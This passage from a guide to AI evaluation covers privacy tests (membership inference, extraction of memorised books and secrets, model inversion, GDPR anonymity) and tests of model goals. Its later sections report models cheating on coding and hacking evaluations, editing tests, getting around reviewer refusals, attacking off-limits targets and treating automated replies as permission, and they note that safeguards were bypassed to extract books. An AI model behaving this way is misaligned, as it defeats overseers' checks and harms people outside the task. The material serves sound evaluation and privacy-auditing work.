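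The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. Inserted documents became about 2.2 per cent more probable per token than their partners, and the difference was in the expected direction in 85.4 per cent of pairs, so the model had clearly retained something. But attacks that used only the target model reached an AUROC of at most 0.566, because they mainly measured how difficult a document was.

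Comparing the target with another model helped, especially if the other model was very similar:

| Model used for comparison | AUROC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The published model from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

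The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A collection is easier to detect than a single document because random differences between documents average out.

Single documents remained hard to identify as training data. Even with the best comparison model, the basic attack found 3.8 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and a version that allowed for the noise in each document's score found 8.8 per cent. If 5 per cent of candidates were members, only 17 per cent of the documents the basic attack flagged would be members. The basic attack did better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, finding 52 per cent of them with a threshold set for those posts alone.

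Averaging over many records doesn't remove a systematic difference between members and non-members. When Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of scientific papers into the training data, other papers in the same style also became more probable, and this effect was larger than that of membership itself. When they compared 13 papers that they had never inserted with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An organisation that wants to show that a developer used its archive therefore needs non-members of the same kind for comparison, however large the archive is.

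Repetition again made detection easier. The attack found 79 per cent of papers inserted eight times, though this figure is imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs. Later training to turn the model into an assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect of a single insertion intact. These results come from one model with 1 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to much larger models.

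### Whether the test can prove that a model used someone's data

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference can't give a court convincing evidence about a commercial model. An accuser must show that the attack would probably not have flagged the record if the developer had left it out. An outsider can't test this because they don't have the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model without the record.

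The obvious substitutes for retraining have weaknesses. Articles published after the model's cutoff date differ from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after the date are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, so that none of them are in the training data. An author could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publishing a text influences what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about them.

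Rezaei and Liu (2022) also object, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, so a developer could discredit an auditor in court by showing how often the attack fails on such records.

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence:

- **A random canary.** A publisher hides a randomly chosen nine-digit code in an article and later ranks all one billion possible codes by the model's loss. If the code had no influence on the training data, it is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it falls in the lowest 1 per cent is therefore 1 per cent, whatever the model or the rest of its data.
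- **A watermark.** The publisher uses a secret key to favour certain words slightly throughout a text, then tests whether the model has picked up the preference. This can work when only 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark, but few publishers supply that much of a web-scale dataset.
- **Verbatim output.** The model reproduces a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

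The first two require the publisher to act before the developer collects the data, so they can't help with texts already online. The argument is also weaker for models like OLMo, whose data and training procedure are public. An accuser with enough money can train a comparison model for these, although Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that this would support a claim about a collection far better than one about a single document.

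### What a negative result shows

An attack that does no better than chance shows only that this attack, with this access, did not identify these records on average. That may be weak evidence that training left no detectable effect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the attacks that used only the target model nearly failed, but a comparison with a similar model revealed a clear effect of training.

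A few people can also be easy to identify even when an attack performs poorly on average. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of members with certainty but has an AUROC of only about 0.51. In a dataset of a million patients, it would expose 1,000 of them.

A negative result for a model's initial training doesn't cover later fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset several times. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success was strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. This ratio is easy to compute and can serve as a warning sign. A high ratio is a good reason to run the full attack, but a low one can't rule out a few exposed records, because the ratio is an average.

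Membership tests don't replace extraction tests. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the membership test LiRA identified a text and how easily the model could be made to output it.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* warns that well-equipped attackers may succeed two to three times as often as standard tests suggest, and that no single success rate is acceptable for every model. The hospital in the first example should therefore plan the test before training. It can randomly hold out some patients with HIV, so that members and non-members have the same disease and differ only by chance. It can then run LiRA with shadow models trained in the same way as the real one. With 2,000 patients held out, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is two people, too few for a reliable estimate. The hospital should either report the true positive rate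 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent (20 people) or repeat the test with different random splits.

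## Testing whether training data can be extracted

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training examples, and extraction means getting the model to output them. Extraction is usually more serious than membership inference, because the attacker obtains content they didn't already have. Successful extraction shows that the model memorised the text, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out memorisation, since a different prompt might still work.

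### What counts as extraction

An output can match a training text even if the model did not memorize it. The text may be easy to predict, as when the model continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". Short texts can also match by chance. A random four-digit number matches a given PIN about once in 10,000 tries. Testers therefore prefer long, unusual passages, and check how often the model produces similar passages that were not in its training data.

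The passage may also appear in many other sources. A model can memorise a Bible verse from thousands of web pages, so completing a verse quoted in a novel doesn't show that it memorised the novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When tested on one copyrighted book, it could continue only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

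Sometimes the model merely repeats its prompt. Emails often quote the message they answer, so the first half of an email, used as the prompt, may contain the sentence that the tester hopes to extract from the second half. The tester should discard any target that already appears in the prompt.

### The standard test

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their later work, published in 2023, set the pattern for the test that most developers now use:

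1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix.
3. Let the model continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. Count a success only if the next 50 tokens, the suffix, match the original exactly.
5. Repeat this for thousands of passages and report the share of successes, called the extraction rate.

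Larger models have higher extraction rates. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. The rate was 0.76 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 per cent for 2.8 billion and 3.07 per cent for 12 billion. Phone numbers were also easier to extract if they occurred more often in the training data.

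Longer prefixes reveal more memorised text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, in short pieces, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent with prefixes of 800 tokens. But an attacker must already have the prefix, and someone who holds 800 tokens of a medical file usually has less to gain from the next 50. A test report should therefore give the prefix length and explain how an attacker might have obtained that much text.

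### From one attempt to many

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, whereas most products sample their tokens and let users try again. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage on which the greedy test failed because one token of the original was only the model's second choice, and the output diverged from the original after that point. With ordinary sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

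Their probabilistic version of the test calculates this chance for each passage:

*p*_z = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given the prefix and the correct tokens so far. The model only has to process the passage once, so this costs no more than the greedy test, but the tester needs the output probabilities. The number of attempts *n* needed for a chance *P* of at least one success is

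*n* ≥ ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *p*_z)

For *p*_z = 0.001 and *P* = 0.9, this gives about 2,300 attempts. An attacker could make them for about $23 at one cent each, yet a tester who makes a single greedy attempt may conclude that the passage doesn't leak. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

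If attackers could sample without limit, the extraction rate would be 9.04 per cent for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 16.07 per cent for the largest one, far above the greedy rates. These maximums include passages that would take an enormous number of attempts to extract. Even with 500,000 attempts per passage, there were only 4.4 per cent of passages that the smaller model had a 90 per cent chance of producing. The figure was 0.3 per cent for emails from another collection that the model had not seen, so most of the matches came from memorisation rather than luck.

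The greedy test can also overstate the risk from someone who gets only a few tries. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of passages with at least an even chance of appearing approached the greedy rate only after about 17 sampled attempts per passage. The choice of test can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less when Hayes and colleagues allowed repeated sampling.

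### Canary exposure

A developer who wants to measure the leakage of short secrets can plant canaries, the made-up records used in privacy audits. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure. The tester puts a random secret into the training data, trains the model, and ranks all possible secrets from most to least probable according to the model:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

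A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values. Its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, if the true value ranks first, and about 19.9 bits if it ranks 1,000th. The rank is also the number of guesses an attacker would need if he tried the candidates in order.

A secret that was not in the training data has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ of reaching an exposure of *k* bits or more, so about one in 1,000 such secrets would reach ten bits by chance. The developer can plant some canaries once and others ten or 100 times to find out how many repetitions it takes before secrets start to leak.

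High exposure doesn't mean the model will readily output the secret. Suppose it gives the true code a probability of one in a million and every other code about one in a billion. The exposure is then 29.9 bits, the maximum, but someone who sampled codes from the model would need a million tries on average. An attacker who can see the probabilities and rank all the candidates would find the code on the first guess.

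### Books in open-weight models

Extraction rates are averaged over many documents, so they can hide the complete memorisation of a few. Cooper and colleagues looked at individual books instead. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

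The test used 100-token passages starting every ten characters in each book. For each passage, it measured the probability that the model, given the first half, would produce the second half exactly. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall in at least one second half whose probability reaches a given threshold. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, threshold 1% | Same book, threshold 50% | *Sandman Slim*, threshold 1% |
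|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2 per cent even at a threshold of 0.1 per cent. A plaintiff therefore can't infer from one memorised book that a model memorised another, and a low average doesn't let a developer rule out memorisation.

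The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. In one of these books, no suffix had a probability above 10⁻¹³ per cent, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold of 0.1 per cent is therefore very cautious, and the results probably understate how much the models memorised.

The test supplies a prefix for every suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that a reader could get the whole book. For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues started Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, and inserted chapter headings where the model tended to stop. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was an extreme case among the books they tested.

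### Books from production models

These experiments measured the weights directly. A chatbot is harder to test because it answers a prompt instead of continuing it, may refuse to reproduce a book, and often has filters around it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short opening, usually a sentence or two, and repeatedly told the model to continue. Two models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

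Chatbots rarely reproduce a whole book without small changes, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. The researchers allowed small gaps between matching stretches but counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Refused at first | Cost of the continuation requests |
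|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The models ran with different settings, so the table isn't a ranking of how much they memorised. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text, but even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue it.

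GPT-4.1's result of 4 per cent reflects its refusals as much as what it memorised. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but sometimes fulfilled an identical request after a delay. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about a safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to continue may still have memorised the rest of the book. A developer could check by running the model without filters and calculating the probability it assigns to each passage, including those it normally refuses to continue.

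Ahmed and colleagues describe a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. If that view prevails, an output filter would keep the text from users but leave the infringing copy in the weights.

### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters to estimate how much a model can memorise. Some of the training data was random, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

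At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than 0.02 bits per token. Even well-compressed English takes a few bits per token, so the model could memorise only a small fraction of its data word for word. But a secret nine-digit number takes only 29.9 bits, roughly the capacity of eight parameters. A capacity estimate can therefore refute the claim that a model stores all its training data, but it can't rule out that the model stores a particular person's number.

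The figure of 3.6 bits also depends on the model and the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. For LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports lower-bound estimates of up to 2 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits each, the roughly 65,000 numbers that LoRA adds to one large matrix could hold more than 4,000 nine-digit secrets, so keeping the addition small does not guarantee that the model won't leak a customer database.

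### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits extraction as well as membership inference. Suppose one training record contains a random nine-digit secret. An attacker using a model trained without that record has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the secret. If training has a privacy limit of ε = 2, including the record can raise this chance to at most e² ≈ 7.4 in a billion, plus the small allowance δ.

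Repetition weakens this protection quickly. If the secret appears in ten records, the limit on the increase becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the guarantee no longer rules out a success rate of nearly one in two. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates and state what counts as one record, since a person may have many records.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model from Google, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models. Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because it protects the fine-tuning data but not the much larger pretraining dataset.

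Private training still makes models less capable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared models by FactScore, which measures how much of what a model writes is factually supported. On AI topics, the privately trained VaultGemma averaged 43.2 per cent, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 51.9 per cent. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent, barely above GPT-2's 39.1, and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B may be due to other differences in training, because VaultGemma used the training data of an earlier generation of models than Gemma 3.

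### Model inversion

An image classifier outputs probabilities for a fixed set of classes, so a tester can't prompt it to recite a training photograph. Model inversion works backwards from the output. The attacker chooses a class *y* and searches for the input *x* that the model most strongly assigns to it:

*x** = argmaxₓ [ln *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

*R* is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ controls its strength. An attacker with access to the weights can start from a grey image and follow the gradient, as in the search for adversarial examples. Here, though, the goal is an input that reveals what the model learned about the class, rather than one that causes an error.

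Whether the result is a leak depends on what the class represents. If the class is "cat", the search may produce something like a typical cat, which reveals nothing about any particular photograph. If a door camera has one class for each employee, a typical image of the class "Employee 17" may show that employee's face, which is a leak even if the image doesn't match any single training photograph.

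To check for this, the tester can have a face-matching program or a person pick the right employee from 100 candidates, using only the reconstruction. Random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The tester can also compare the reconstruction with other photographs of the same employee to see whether the model kept details of individual images. If the reconstruction includes a bandage that the employee wore only in a training photograph, the model probably memorised that photograph.

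Some attacks use an image generator to make the reconstruction look realistic. The generator may add convincing but false details, so a clear face is weaker evidence than a correct match. The tester should also run the generator without the target model to see how often it produces a match by itself.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance to national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that not every such model is anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to output it.

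A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone can extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and an insignificant probability that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Assessors must consider all the means that the organisation responsible for the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can't be anonymous, because it is meant to reproduce personal data.

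The EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to a model's operation if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, even if the developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The earlier violation should then not affect the model's later use.

If testers repeatedly extract a real person's private number with a method that outsiders would plausibly use, and rule out guessing and common text as explanations, the developer has little basis for calling the model anonymous. A test that extracts nothing is much weaker evidence in the developer's favour. If testers try to extract the records of 10,000 randomly chosen people and fail every time, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of people at risk is about 0.03 per cent. For a training set that covers a million people, that bound still allows for about 300 people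 whose data the same attack could extract.

According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person in the data. An average extraction rate can't establish this, as the experiments with books show. Testers should therefore add to the random sample the people most at risk, such as those whose details appear many times in the training data. They should also test the weights without filters, because the organisation responsible for the model may have access to the weights even if its customers don't.

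The legal standard covers more than verbatim extraction. The EDPB also mentions membership inference and model inversion, and notes that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate. A test that counts only exact matches would miss a false and damaging statement that the model inferred about a real person.

Tests can estimate these probabilities, but a regulator has to decide whether they are insignificant, based on evidence the developer has to supply. According to *Training and deploying AI within the GDPR framework*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, if the developer doesn't show that its safeguards withstand testing, the regulator may conclude that the developer didn't take effective measures to make the model anonymous.

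## Testing whether behaviour keeps to the intended goal

In an extraction test, the tester can compare an output with the original text, but in a test of a model's goal, the tester has to infer the goal from what the model does. This is impossible in any situation where the intended goal and a substitute call for the same act, as they usually did for the support assistant trained on customers' ratings.

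"Goal" here means the objective that best predicts a model's behaviour across situations. The word doesn't imply that the model has wishes.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

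The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one in training. If the agent had died or got stuck, it would have shown a failure of capability instead.

Langosco and colleagues state the difference formally. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average over the paths τ that it takes,

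*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is the probability of the same path if the policy is a fixed mechanism with no goal, averaged over possible mechanisms. The researchers could calculate both probabilities only in a very small game, but the definition requires evidence of competence as well as a bad result.

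Counting coins would have been a poor test of whether the agent was seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from better survival. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

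Invented numbers can illustrate why moving the coin makes a level informative. Suppose an agent seeking the coin gets a misplaced coin 95 per cent of the time, and one running for the end of the level gets it 55 per cent of the time. The second agent is then nine times as likely to miss the coin (45 per cent against 5), so three misses in a row multiply the odds that the tested agent is running for the end by 729. Both agents behave identically on the original levels, so no number of successes there would change the odds.

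More than one substitute goal can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the second explanation. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as a failure only if the developer had intended the agent to go for the line.

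Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. A tester should therefore check which features never varied in training, because a model can learn a substitute goal based on those features without anyone noticing.

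### Designing a test

A test of a language model can follow the same logic:

1. **Write down the intended goal and the permitted means.** Include what the model should do if it can't reach the goal by those means.
2. **Build cases where the goal and a likely substitute call for different acts.** Each case should have an acceptable way out, even if that is only to stop and report the problem.
3. **Add control cases.** These show whether the model can do the task when nothing tempts it towards the substitute, and whether it understands the rule.
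4. **Vary the incentives and the wording.** Change one thing at a time, such as a deadline, a displayed score or the firmness of a prohibition.
5. **Grade the actions as well as the outcome.** A good outcome can come from luck or from forbidden means.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Agent Goal Misalignment Testing* notes that if the stated objective is ambiguous, deciding whether a model achieved the intended goal is partly subjective. It adds that a comprehensive test would have to anticipate every way of misinterpreting the objective, which is very difficult for complex goals.

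### An invented example: the ticket that should stay open

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer refund requests. The model can issue refunds of up to £50 and is instructed to pass larger ones to staff. The intended goal is to get each customer the right refund. If the model learned a different goal in training, a likely one is closing tickets, since nearly every successful ticket in training ended with the model closing it.

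The tester gives two models 100 cases of each kind below. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Correct act | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 refund | Pay it and close the ticket | 97% | 58% |
| £80 refund, with a direct order to pass it on | Pass it to staff | 98% | 55% |
| £80 refund, with only the general instructions | Pass it to staff | 40% | 52% |

If the tester had run only the last kind of case, model B would have looked better than model A. The controls show that B fails at about the same rate whatever the task, and its transcripts contain wrong order numbers and unfinished steps, which suggests that it lacks the ability. Model A can pass tickets on but usually doesn't unless directly ordered to. The direct order raises A's success rate by 58 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about ±10 points). For B, the difference is 3 points (±14).

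The transcripts show that ignorance of the limit can't explain most of Model A's failures. In 57 of the 60, A closed the ticket with a reassuring message, and in 50 of those it had first tried to pay the £80 and received an error that stated the limit.

The result is still consistent with two substitute goals, closing tickets and avoiding staff. The tester can distinguish them with tickets that only a member of staff can close. A model that aims to close tickets should contact staff about these, and one that aims to avoid staff should leave them open. The tester can also remove the running total of closed tickets from the prompt. If A's premature closures drop from 57 to 15, the total was a large part of the cause, and removing it gives the shop a simple partial remedy. That wouldn't show that the model is safe with every other kind of score.

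### When passing requires cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what it is meant to measure. It is hard to count in ordinary programming tests, because a model can pass with either correct code or a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the instructions, so a pass must come from a trick.

For example, the instructions may imply that a function should return 2, while one altered test passes only if it returns 3. In another version, the researchers kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the researchers used the pass rate as the cheating rate. The main set had 349 tasks based on repairs to real software,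 each in both versions.

GPT-5, the strongest of the 2025 models tested, passed 76 per cent of the software tasks with one altered test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On a set of 103 shorter programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code with special handling for the tested cases.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on the cheating rate:

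| Change | Tasks, all with contradictory tests | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording instead of loose wording | Short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict wording instead of looser wording | Software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% |

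The last row suggests that much of the cheating happened because the models had no recognised way to give up, although adding one helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss but blocked only one way of cheating.

The cheating rate counts only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops and reports the contradiction. The rate therefore reflects both a model's tendency to cheat and its skill at cheating, which may partly explain why stronger models generally had higher rates. A tester who wants to measure the tendency alone should also read the failed attempts. Some passes may also be honest misunderstandings, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in one case where a model justified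 its code by citing compatibility with older software.

A later study looked for cheating in tests not designed to provoke it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked had tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating attempts, unlike the pattern in ImpossibleBench. Even if all of GPT-5.4's runs were independent, its confidence interval would be about 11 to 17 per cent, so the figures don't reliably rank the three OpenAI models.

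### How cheating changes a capability score

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

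The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A developer that published only one of them could make the same model look ordinary or extraordinary, depending on which figure it chose.

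The best remedy is to repair the tasks and run them again, because no scoring rule can show what the model would have done without the shortcut. METR also believes that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, which agrees with the ImpossibleBench results. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

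### Staying within the authorised scope

A model can pursue the right goal by means that nobody authorised. Scope tests measure this by giving the model a task, a limit on what it may access or change, and a reason to exceed that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two of the company's models on several such tests. In the first three rows, both models ran at maximum reasoning effort and without system-level safeguards.

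| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has refused an action | Retrying it or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The environment has denied access or shown a warning | Looking for another way to do the forbidden thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise, with an easier target that is off limits | A substantial attack on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
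| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra's score of zero in the hacking exercise probably doesn't reflect inability, because the off-limits target was about as hard as some of the easier problems in the same collection, and Astra is the more capable hacker of the two models. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI built this test after the breach of Hugging Face in July. It says it did not train Astra on copies of the situation, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It warns that two planted targets are limited evidence about other boundaries. OpenAI later updated some of these tests, so newer scores may not be comparable.

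The British institute's test gave the opposite ranking. Its staff placed the models in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off, and the models could not reach any real system.

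To complete an attack, a model must both go out of scope and have the skill to succeed. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it stayed in scope or that it attacked and failed. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol could also come from Astra's greater skill. As in the refund example, the tester can check for differences in skill by giving each model a similar target that it is authorised to attack, and can count attempts separately from completed attacks.

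Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. OpenAI's system card, published almost four weeks before the institute's own report, gives results from the institute's test. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12.0 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12.0 and 29.2 per cent figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so there is no sound basis for averaging them or treating the difference as a trend.

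The wording may also help explain why the rankings disagree. Two of OpenAI's tests begin just after the model has been refused permission, whereas the institute's standard version left the model to infer the limit. Astra may comply with an explicit refusal but still act when no limit is stated. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's hacking exercise also left a limit unstated, and Astra never attacked the off-limits target. Astra may not show the same restraint when the opportunity is less familiar.

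Astra's requests for permission show why testers should grade actions. It often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A judge that gave credit for asking would favour Astra, while one that graded only the outcome would ignore the request. Companies that use such a model must ensure that a request no one has answered blocks the action.

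Real incidents have involved similar ambiguity. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and live internet access. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, and that AISI had opened the internet so that the agents could download tools. The agents therefore had permission to use the internet, but only for some purposes. A test specification should define those purposes, because a list of allowed and forbidden machines can't cover every machine on the internet.

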